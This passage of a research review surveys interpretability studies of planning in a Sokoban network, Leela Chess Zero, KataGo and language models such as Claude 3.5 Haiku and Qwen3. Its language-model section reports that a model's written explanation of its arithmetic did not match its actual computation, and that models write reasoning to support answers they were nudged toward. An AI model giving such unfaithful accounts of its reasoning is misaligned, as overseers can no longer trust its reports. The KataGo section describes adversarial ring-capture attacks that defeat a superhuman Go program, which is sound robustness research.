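| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The first probe could predict box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But when the researchers overwrote a box's direction inside the network, the box moved in the new direction only about half the time. This was partly because the network tended to ignore changes that would obviously make the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall it would later have to leave. The best-case figure counts a success if any of the three other directions worked. This is a fairer test for a network that avoids bad moves, but it also allows three chances to succeed instead of one.

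When the interventions stopped, the network usually dropped the imposed plan and returned to a better one. This may also have been because the interventions changed only one square at a time, leaving the old plan in place everywhere else.

A probe can read the information in the lower rows of the table, but that information hardly affects what the network does. The probe for the next box scored higher than the one for the player's next step, but overwriting the next-box information changed behavior in only about one case in twenty.

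Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search, based on several observations. In one level, it first had a route taking a box down and to the right, and later replaced it, but they never saw two plans at the same time. They also used probes to look for values attached to plans. A probe covering the whole board recovered the network's own estimate of future reward almost exactly. A probe covering single squares did worse, and its readings showed no sign of a value attached to each route. The researchers suspect that the whole-board probe was only counting the squares the player was going to visit, since every move reduces the reward by the same amount.

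Another check compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm. The number of positions A* had to examine in a level was barely related to the number of thinking steps the network needed, though the two should rise together if the network searched in a similar way.

### How the network builds its plan

Probes combine many activations, so they can hide which ones matter. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the network directly and found that 20 of them track the future path of a box in one direction. A "down" channel, for example, has a high value at every square from which the network will push a box down. Ten more channels do the same for the player, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels, and ablating them did far more damage than ablating the other 37.

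Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps and others hold moves further ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the short-term channel holds the first push and the long-term channel holds the second. Once the first box has gone through, the second push moves into the short-term channel.

Changing these channels directly gave better control than the probes had. In the best-case test, changing the box channels altered the network's moves as intended 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for the earlier probe. Changing the player channels worked 53.2% of the time, against 20.7% for the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had put weight on the path channels and also on others that merely varied along with them, so editing activations with a probe also changes channels that do not cause the move. This explanation rests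 mainly on the player result, because the difference for boxes is within the margin of error. The player result means that the probe's weak control over the player's steps was partly due to the probe, and that the network does use a plan for those steps.

The highest score, 99.7%, came from four channels that collect the next move and pass it to the output. This is weak evidence of planning because changing those channels is almost the same as changing the move itself.

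Taufeeque and colleagues then traced how the routes come about, using the network's kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square, so that the result for a square depends on its neighbors. The process has four parts:

- **Starting.** Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the player, and start short pieces of route beside them.
- **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen each piece by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. If the "down" channel is active at one square, the forward kernel activates it at the square below. Separate kernels start turns, but their weights are smaller, so routes run straight until something stops them.
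- **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The extension kernels pass these back along the route in the same way as positive ones, which weakens a route that leads nowhere.
- **Choosing.** Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the strongest direction wins.

The extension kernels encode where a push will take a box. The network has therefore learned part of a model of the game without being given one in training.

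In one level, the network pruned a route that ran into a wall. The route grew backward from a target to a junction, continued upward, then turned right into the wall. Negative activations spread back from the wall, the other branch at the junction became active, and this branch joined the route from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network kept its first route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this kind of change on positions from 512 levels. It stopped the route from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term channels. They expected a lower figure for the short-term channels, which also turn negative when directions compete.

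To test how the network chooses between routes, the researchers used a level with two equally good ones. Both were active in the network at first, but within a couple of steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

This reopens the question of search. The earlier study had found neither two plans at once nor any value for comparing them. Here the network represented two routes at once, and the strength of their activations determined which one it chose. In the conference talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this "sort of a value function" and present the network as a mesa-optimizer. Whether it meets their definition of search depends on what counts as evaluating a plan. A route's activations get stronger if it meets a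 target and weaker if it meets an obstacle, so its predicted result affects the choice. But there is no sign that the network scores each complete plan and then compares the scores.

The strength of a route also does not track the reward that the network was trained on. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, so a short route earns more than a long one, but the activations do not reflect length. The network usually takes the short route anyway, because routes grow at a limited speed and the short one connects first.

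To separate the two, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activations with two squares missing from each, and the network took the long route. When the long route had three squares missing and the short one had two, it took the short route. This is a single hand-made level, but it shows a preference that ordinary play would hide, because someone who watched the network choose short routes in many levels would reasonably infer that it valued short routes.

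The same knowledge of the kernels also explained why the network fails on some large levels. In levels where boxes have to travel through a long zigzag, it succeeds on grids of up to 15 by 15 and fails on larger ones, however much thinking time it has. On large grids, the activations fade as a route gets longer, because the network trained only on small boards. When the researchers multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain the routes by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. So the network failed because its plan faded before it was complete, which is a limit on ability. Larger multipliers could make the network unstable and leave it stuck on wrong routes.

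Four other DRCs, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions, so the main results do not depend on a single training run. Taufeeque and colleagues still cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Sometimes a tiny change, such as moving the player by one square, changes the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers have examined only the DRC in this detail, and a different kind of network might learn another method.

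### Why the network paces

Near the start of a level, the DRC often walks the player in a loop back to where it began without touching a box, which reduces the reward. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) proposed that on harder levels the network paces to get more time to compute. It has no move for standing still, so walking in a loop lets time pass without changing the puzzle. Judging by the moves alone, one might instead attribute the loops to random error or a useless tendency left over from training.

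In the full study, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Most began in the first five steps. A single early push can ruin a level, so this timing fits the idea that pacing helps the network plan. It would also fit a network that is simply unsettled at the start.

They next used the box probe to compare plans inside and outside cycles, always matching steps from the same point in a game:

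| Measure | Cycles | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the plan at the first step | 51% | 68% |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The network paces when its plan is poor, and the plan improves about 60% faster while it paces. Neither result establishes that the network paces in order to improve its plan. A poor plan has more room to improve, and the comparison matched steps by time, not by plan quality. A poor plan could also cause the pacing, if the network had no clear route to follow and walked aimlessly. In that case, the plan would have improved without the pacing.

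The researchers therefore forced the network to take six thinking steps at the start of a level, which removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another experiment, they waited until the network was about to begin a cycle and froze the player for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of the levels, the player then spent at least 30 steps on the same path it would have taken after the cycle. The median solution in the training levels is also 30 steps long. Walking in a cycle therefore helped the network little more than standing still for the same time.

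These experiments show that extra time can replace pacing, but they don't rule out aimless drifting, because a drifting network would also stop once it had a better plan. In a more informative experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new copies of the network that could choose to stand still. The penalty for standing still ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 across copies, while the penalty for a move was always 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more the network stood still, but the total number of steps it spent on cycles and standing still remained about the same. If the extra time had been useless, training should have reduced this total, because standing still was always penalized. The copies solved between 60% and 70% of the levels, so their skill was similar but not identical.

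The researchers also checked a network with no memory. It represents a plan too, but it has to work the plan out again for every move. Its plans did not get better as a game went on, so such a network would gain nothing from pacing.

Internal evidence thus changed the interpretation of these loops from a fault to a useful behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the cycles deliberate, but that word can suggest too much. A probe they trained to detect whether the network was in a cycle scored an F1 of 31.0%, against 12.8% for a probe that always predicted a cycle, and they concluded that the network probably does not represent that it is pacing. The evidence shows that training favored pacing because it gave the plan time to improve, but not that the network chooses to pace after predicting that this will help. A learned habit of moving harmlessly until some route becomes strong enough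 would produce the same loops.

Some cycles do not have this use. About a quarter of the early cycles remained after the forced thinking steps were added, and in some cycles the plan improved no faster than it did elsewhere. In a smaller DRC, with one layer and one tick per move, the thinking steps removed only about 60% of the cycles, which suggests that more of them were accidental.

In one hand-made level with two equally good routes, the network went three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. When the researchers fixed its plan on either route at the outset, it took that route without the detour. The loop seems to have been an accidental result of switching between two plans of similar strength.

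The network also walks in circles after it has made a level unsolvable, until the game runs out of time. When counting cycles in the retraining experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues excluded those after the last box placement, because otherwise the totals would have depended mostly on the time limit. In a record of the player's movements, these cycles might look much like the network's other cycles. But forced thinking steps can remove a cycle only if the network still has something to work out, which it doesn't in an unsolvable level.

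## Why do chess and Go programs that look ahead still choose losing moves?

The Sokoban network failed on some large levels because its plan faded before it was complete. Researchers have found a different failure in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, whose network sometimes ranks the winning move first in its middle layers but ranks another move first in its output.

### Leela's network and the engine around it

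The network processes a position once and produces two main outputs. Its policy head gives every legal move a probability, and its value head estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The full engine adds a hand-written search program, which runs the network many times as it explores possible continuations. At each position it explores, the search follows the move with the highest

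Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move).

Q is the average result the search has found so far after that move, P is the policy head's probability for the move, and c sets the balance between the two. The search therefore starts with high-probability moves and keeps returning to those that turn out well. The value head evaluates each new position the search reaches, and the search adds the result to the averages of the moves that led there. The engine then plays the move the search has visited most.

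Leela's training games come from the same search playing against itself. The policy head learns to predict, in one pass, the share of visits that the search gave each move, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. When the network plays without search, it takes the policy head's top move, so any look-ahead must happen inside its 15 layers. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, according to Jenner and colleagues.

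### How the network represents later moves

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play for both sides. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because a quick impression of the board might be enough for those, and puzzles that the main network got wrong. The remaining 22,500 or so positions are unusually sharp. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

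In a typical puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. The patching experiment showed that the choice of first move depends heavily on the activations at the square where the follow-up move lands.

To find how this information reaches the first move, the researchers examined attention heads, the components that carry information between squares. Leela has 360 of them, and each uses a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers to set how much information flows from every square to every other. In one head in layer 12, L12H12, the number for the flow from the follow-up square back to the first move's square was often large. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a drop of 1.5 takes a probability from 50% to 18%.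 Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute what the follow-up move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose connections resemble the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the follow-up was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for knights and bishops. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. Blocking the heads for the wrong pieces had little effect.

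Finally, a probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that the network looks ahead in such positions. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares lines. They also did not work out the full procedure it uses.

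*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined how far ahead a chess network looks and whether it compares alternative lines. Probes could detect the player's fourth move in a line, counting the move about to be played, but with low accuracy. Cruz calls this the seventh move because he counts both players' moves. For the comparison, Cruz found 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each with its own follow-up, where the network gave each option a probability of about one half. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one best line, but they suggest that the network weighs alternatives.

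How the network looks ahead also depends on the type of position. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the first piece and the line ends in checkmate, while another head is more active in lines without a mate. The heads respond to similar patterns of squares whether the moves are near or distant. This could reflect a general method of looking ahead or a large stock of learned patterns, and Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

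### Winning moves that disappear

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the network solved, so their results give little information about its mistakes. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the mistakes by reading out the network's preferred moves after each layer. The policy head normally reads the activations after the last layer. To apply it to an earlier layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and let the policy head read the result. This version of the logit lens involves no training, so it avoids the risk that a probe solves part of the puzzle itself. But it shows what the network would do if its later layers did nothing, which never happens in normal play.

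To check that the readings were meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play chess against each other. Ratings rose from 351 before the first layer to about 1,000 in the middle layers, 1,670 after the second-to-last layer, and 2,268 for the whole network.

In one puzzle, the winning move is a rook sacrifice. It had a probability of 88% in layer 10 and 61% in the second-to-last layer, but only 12% in the output. Two rook moves that keep the material had higher output probabilities, 40% and 23%. The chess engine Stockfish rates the position as almost level after either of them, so the network gave up a win.

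Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when the winning move ranks first after some intermediate layer but not in the output. They applied Jenner and colleagues' selection rules and also required the network to find the player's later moves once the first had been played. This gave 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the player gives up material at some point in the winning line, and most of the winning moves are checks or captures. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

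The network may have ranked the right move first by luck in some of these puzzles, since early layers favor captures and a sacrifice often begins with one. A puzzle counted if the right move ranked first in at least one intermediate layer, and the move ranked first in the second-to-last layer in just 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. So it matters whether look-ahead helped find these moves.

### Does look-ahead still work on forgotten puzzles?

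The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same pattern as on solved puzzles, but with smaller effects, partly because a move's probability has less room to fall when it is already low. Removing the single number in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles.

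These results show that the later moves of the winning line are present in the activations and affect the output, but not that the network needed look-ahead to find the winning move. To test whether it did, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move ranked first in the second-to-last layer. When they removed the one connection in L12H12, the winning move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other connections. Removing the matching connection in another head as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a comparable control.

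These figures are lower bounds because information can take other paths, but the experiments have traced the solution to look-ahead in only a minority of the forgotten puzzles. In the rest, the middle layers may have found the move through look-ahead that uses another path, or through a simpler rule.

### What the value head and the training target show

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network chose. The value head's ranking of the two positions therefore doesn't seem to explain most of these errors, but this result may not mean that the network had identified the right move when it chose another.

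However, the value head gave those evaluations after each move had been played. At the original position, it gave forgotten puzzles an average win probability of 21.6%, with a loss more likely than a win, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. After the correct move, the average for forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6%. So neither head identifies the win from the original position of a forgotten puzzle. Comparing the positions after each candidate move takes several passes through the network, a small search that the policy network does not perform when it plays alone.

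Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training had favored the quiet move by running the search from Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle and recording the move probabilities it would have taught the policy head. On average, these put 93.1% of their weight on the winning move, and they ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. The training objective therefore favored the winning moves, but the network had probably not seen these positions in training. It seems to have applied a preference that works well in ordinary games to positions where it fails.

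Much of this forgetting happens in the last layer, where the attention heads run before the feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. After the attention step, the winning move still ranked first in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, so the feed-forward part displaced it from first place in those puzzles. The last layer still makes the network much stronger overall, even though it rejects some winning sacrifices. On the puzzles that the full network solves, the second-to-last layer ranked the right move first only 76.7% of the time.

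The full engine can recover those sacrifices by searching. This is how often it played the winning move in forgotten puzzles when its policy came from the last layer, as usual, or from the second-to-last layer:

| Search budget (positions evaluated) | Policy from the last layer | Policy from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
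| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a search budget of one, the engine plays the policy head's top move, which is by definition wrong in every forgotten puzzle. A larger budget lets it try the sacrifice. The value head then usually scores the resulting position highly, so the search keeps returning to the sacrifice.

### Steering the network away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network drops these moves because its late layers favor safe play. To measure this, they used hand-written formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features of a position, such as king safety and threats against the opponent's pieces. If c is one of these scores, a layer's preference for it is

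Δc = Σ P(move) × [c(after the move) − c(before the move)],

where the sum runs over all legal moves and P is the probability the layer gives each one. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers increasingly favored moves that protected their own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and gave less weight to attacking.

The researchers then computed the direction in the activations that most increases each preference, and shifted the activations the opposite way. The best setting reduced the network's emphasis on countering the opponent's threats in the second-to-last layer. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, the same setting recovered 71.7%. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

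This shows that a push against safe play is enough to bring back most of the forgotten moves, but it is weaker evidence that a preference for safety removed them. Nearly all the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push toward sharp moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues tested this and found that features that mark such moves more clearly did steer somewhat better, but three of the four safety features worked better than that pattern predicted.

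The same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of its effect must be a general push toward attacking moves rather than the recovery of an earlier solution. But with steering in an early layer, about three quarters of the gain on the recovered puzzles appeared in the final layer. This suggests that steering mainly weakened whatever drops the winning move there.

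Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how the network implements the preference for safety. They ran their causal experiments on one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they checked. They also note that the Stockfish scores are only stand-ins for the features the network uses, and that these scores measure the effect of one move at a time.

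### Is a preference for safe play a goal?

Random error does not explain these failures well. The network always plays its top-ranked move, so it repeats each mistake whenever the same position comes up, and its error-incoherence would be zero. Its mistakes also tend to be quiet moves. Someone who knew this and that the network looks ahead might conclude that it is pursuing something other than winning.

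Under Ngo and colleagues' definition, a network has safety as a goal only if it consistently chooses moves by predicting whether they will lead to safe outcomes. The forgotten checkmates are strong evidence that the network does not do this. A forced mate in two ends all danger to the player's king by ending the game, so a network that looked ahead for safety should play it. The quiet moves are also often unsafe. In several of Sandmann and colleagues' worked examples, the value head estimated at least an 89% chance of losing after the quiet move that had replaced the solution.

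The learned-habit explanation fits better. In most games, giving up a piece without a clear return loses, so rating sacrifices lower usually helps. The network seems to do this even when other parts of it have identified a sacrifice that works. Like the robot that turns left at the first junction, it responds to a feature of the situation rather than to where the move leads.

Under looser definitions, a preference for safe play may count as a goal even if nothing in the network predicts whether its moves will lead to safe positions. "Keep your pieces and protect your king" is a short description that predicts many of the network's moves, and Orseau and colleagues would accept a purely reactive system as an agent if a goal describes it well. One could also write the preference as a utility function over positions and compute a MEG score for it.

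One could test whether the stronger definition applies by using positions where only a sacrifice saves the player's own king. A network that aims for king safety should find these sacrifices more often than equally difficult sacrifices that win by attack, while a network that habitually avoids sacrifices should miss both kinds about equally often.

### KataGo and the circular trap

In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the value head usually evaluates the position correctly once the winning move has been played. In Go, researchers found a program that loses because it evaluates the position incorrectly, and searching longer helps only to a limited extent.

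In Go, two players place stones to surround territory, and a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Like Leela's engine, KataGo combines a network with a tree search. The researchers trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies.

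Their first adversary beat KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the patched version, and it found a better trick. It lured KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounded and captured it. Against the original, unpatched KataGo, this adversary won most games at every level of search:

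| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | 97.3% |
| 1 million positions | 82% |
| 10 million positions | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. The researchers estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players when searching 4,096 positions. The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help.

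Wang and colleagues found that for most of each of these games, KataGo's value head gave it a better than 99% chance of winning. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. They also compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Later training against the trick changed the same channels in a similar way, which suggests that they are connected with the mistake.

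KataGo is a planner because it was built to search ahead. Its value estimates support the simpler account that it was trying to win but evaluated positions wrongly. Someone who saw only its moves might instead suspect that it was trying to lose, because it kept walking into the same trap. A deeper search uses the same faulty network to evaluate later positions, so it helps only if it reaches positions where the network can recognize the danger. This is probably why KataGo still lost most of its games when it searched 10 million positions per move, while Leela needed only 2,048 to solve 99.1% of its forgotten puzzles.

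The developer of KataGo responded by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions where the trick was under way. The updated program almost always beat the original adversary. But after more training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of games against the updated program when that program examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense further, along with two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that its usual convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points, might learn a local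 rule for judging groups that fails on large ones.

| Defense | Result against the original adversary | Best results of newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training from positions that show the trick | Program defends well | 56% wins at 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Program defends well | 42% wins at 65,536 positions; another adversary won 81% at 512 but 4% at 4,096 |
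| Vision transformer | Program loses 2.5% of games at 512 positions | 78% wins at 65,536 positions |

Nearly all of the successful new attacks again involved a ring of stones. They differed in details that matter little to a human defender, such as the ring's size and the stones inside it. One adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recovering. This adversary won 91% of its games against a version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions and examined 512 positions per move.

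The defenses increased the computation needed for attacks, and the vision transformer's failure is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that practices only against an equal copy of itself may rarely have to defend a ring, so it may settle on a way of judging groups that works in all its own games. They did not test this directly, but they propose training against more varied opponents as a possible remedy.

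## Do language models plan ahead internally?

Leela can look several moves ahead before it makes one. Language models may also plan ahead, instead of choosing each word only when they reach it. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and in basic training they are trained only to predict the next token. But they can write rhyming couplets, and a writer who thinks of the rhyme only at the last word will often get stuck.

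A language model's attention heads can read the activations it computed at earlier tokens. The model could therefore choose the last word of a line before writing the first, store that choice in its activations, and read it at every later step.

A model can also plan in writing, since many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call a plan explicit if it is part of the model's output and implicit if it exists only in the activations. An explicit plan is easy to read, but it may not describe what the network computes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found instead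 that one pathway in its activations estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95.

Maar and colleagues describe a related case, in which a prompt nudges a model toward a wrong answer and the model often writes reasoning that supports it. The model seems to settle on the answer before it writes the reasoning, so an implicit plan can shape text that looks like an explicit plan.

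### Preparing for later words, or leaving useful traces

Activations at one token often help the model at later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible reasons. In pre-caching, the model computes something for possible use at later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In the breadcrumbs case, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this also helps later. For example, a model that reads "Paris" may compute that it is a city because this helps predict the next word, and the same information may help twenty words later, which would be breadcrumbs. Computing the population of Paris for possible use later, when it doesn't help predict the next word, would be pre-caching.

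Training can produce pre-caching because an error at a later token also changes how the model computes activations at earlier tokens. In what they call myopic training, Wu and colleagues blocked this part of the training signal, so that the computation at each token was trained only to predict the next token. If a myopic model does as well as a normal one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the normal model's performance.

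The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The network reads a series of random numbers, and at unpredictable points it must output the sum of the sines of the previous ten. Computing each sine as its number arrives doesn't help with the current output, but it spreads out the work needed for later sums. The normally trained networks did this and had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the sum came up. The myopic networks had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

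The result was different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model design with 124 million weights, and found a prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not see any earlier words had an error of 5.33, so nearly all the benefit of earlier words was available without preparing for the future. In a second family of models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion weights, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size.

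Wu and colleagues' experiment shows only which training signal a computation depends on. It doesn't show that a model represents a later word in advance, although they describe pre-caching as deliberate.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third source of such information, which they call circuit sharing. A language model uses the same weights at every position in a text, so if it learns a computation that helps in one place, it will also perform that computation in places where it doesn't help.

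Rofin and colleagues studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares do not affect which moves are legal next, yet the network still represents them. By retraining the network step by step, the researchers estimated how much these representations came from pre-caching (computing information for later predictions) and from circuit sharing (reusing a computation needed elsewhere). The 95% interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing, so sharing probably contributed more. Information that looks like preparation can therefore be a by-product of a computation the network needed elsewhere.

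### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence that a language model plans comes from a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that the model improvised, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. The alternative was that it chose a rhyming word first and wrote toward it.

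The researchers trained a second network to reproduce much of Haiku's computation with 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often match something recognizable, such as a word, a sound or a topic. They then traced which features activated which others. At the line break before the second line, features for the rhyming sound had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These in turn raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

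They tested this by changing features in Haiku itself:

- **Where the plan is.** They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", at one token at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.
- **Words along the way.** The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, Haiku changed the middle of the line to suit "habit".
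- **Whole lines.** They inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

These results are much stronger evidence of planning than a successful probe would be, because changing the planned rhyme also changed the words leading up to it. Haiku usually wrote a sensible sentence around the inserted word.

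In that example, Haiku followed the imposed plan even though the inserted word broke the rhyme, whereas the Sokoban network tended to ignore changes that would obviously make a level unsolvable. The inserted feature may have been too strong for Haiku to override. Still, the experiment shows that a stored word guides the line, but not that Haiku checks whether the word is a good choice. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, as candidates in a search would be, but these tests don't show how Haiku chooses between them.

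Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or their 30 million features may not include ones for the right words. They also note that their methods satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from the successes. The couplet is good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but we can't infer from it how often language models plan.

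### Planning a word and writing toward it

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for calling something a plan. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to write something that leads up to it (backward planning). A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and later output it. That is not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

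One study tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on sentences where a small word depends on the one after it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. Every model was good at producing "a", the more common article. The two smallest models never produced "an" where it was needed, the middle ones sometimes did, and the largest did so more than 80% of the time.

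Features for "accountant" were active in the 14B model before it wrote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero, the model became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely. Boosting random features did not help. To check whether the features raised the probability of "an" directly, the researchers repeated the test while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect mostly disappeared, so the planned word seems to work through other features that select the article.

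The smaller models' mistakes illustrate the problem this report began with. Given two dogs, one of which leaves, a small Qwen3 model will write "there are 1 dog". The model computes the right number, since it writes "1" even after the wrong verb. Nearly all the errors go toward the more common form, which fits the learned-habit explanation well and the noisy-policy explanation badly. The internal evidence also supports the learned-habit explanation. When the middle-sized models failed to write "an", they had far fewer planning features active than when they succeeded, so little counteracted the habit of writing "a".

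The models' ability to plan also depended on the task. In Spanish, where a model must choose "el" or "la" before a noun, no model chose "la" reliably, and changing the planning features had little effect. In ten Chinese sentences, the researchers swapped the planned noun and checked whether the model changed the measure word before it. The measure word changed in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest.

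### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14B model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme. In the cases they examined closely, the larger models began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal the end of a line of poetry made the models attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with. This resembles the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku.

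The rhyme still affected the line before its last word. The researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another sound and measured how soon the new second line departed from the original. They compared this with ordinary resampling, in which the model rewrites the line with some randomness. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, the replacement changed the wording no more than resampling did. In the 8B and 14B models, it changed the wording more, and the line ended in the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time.

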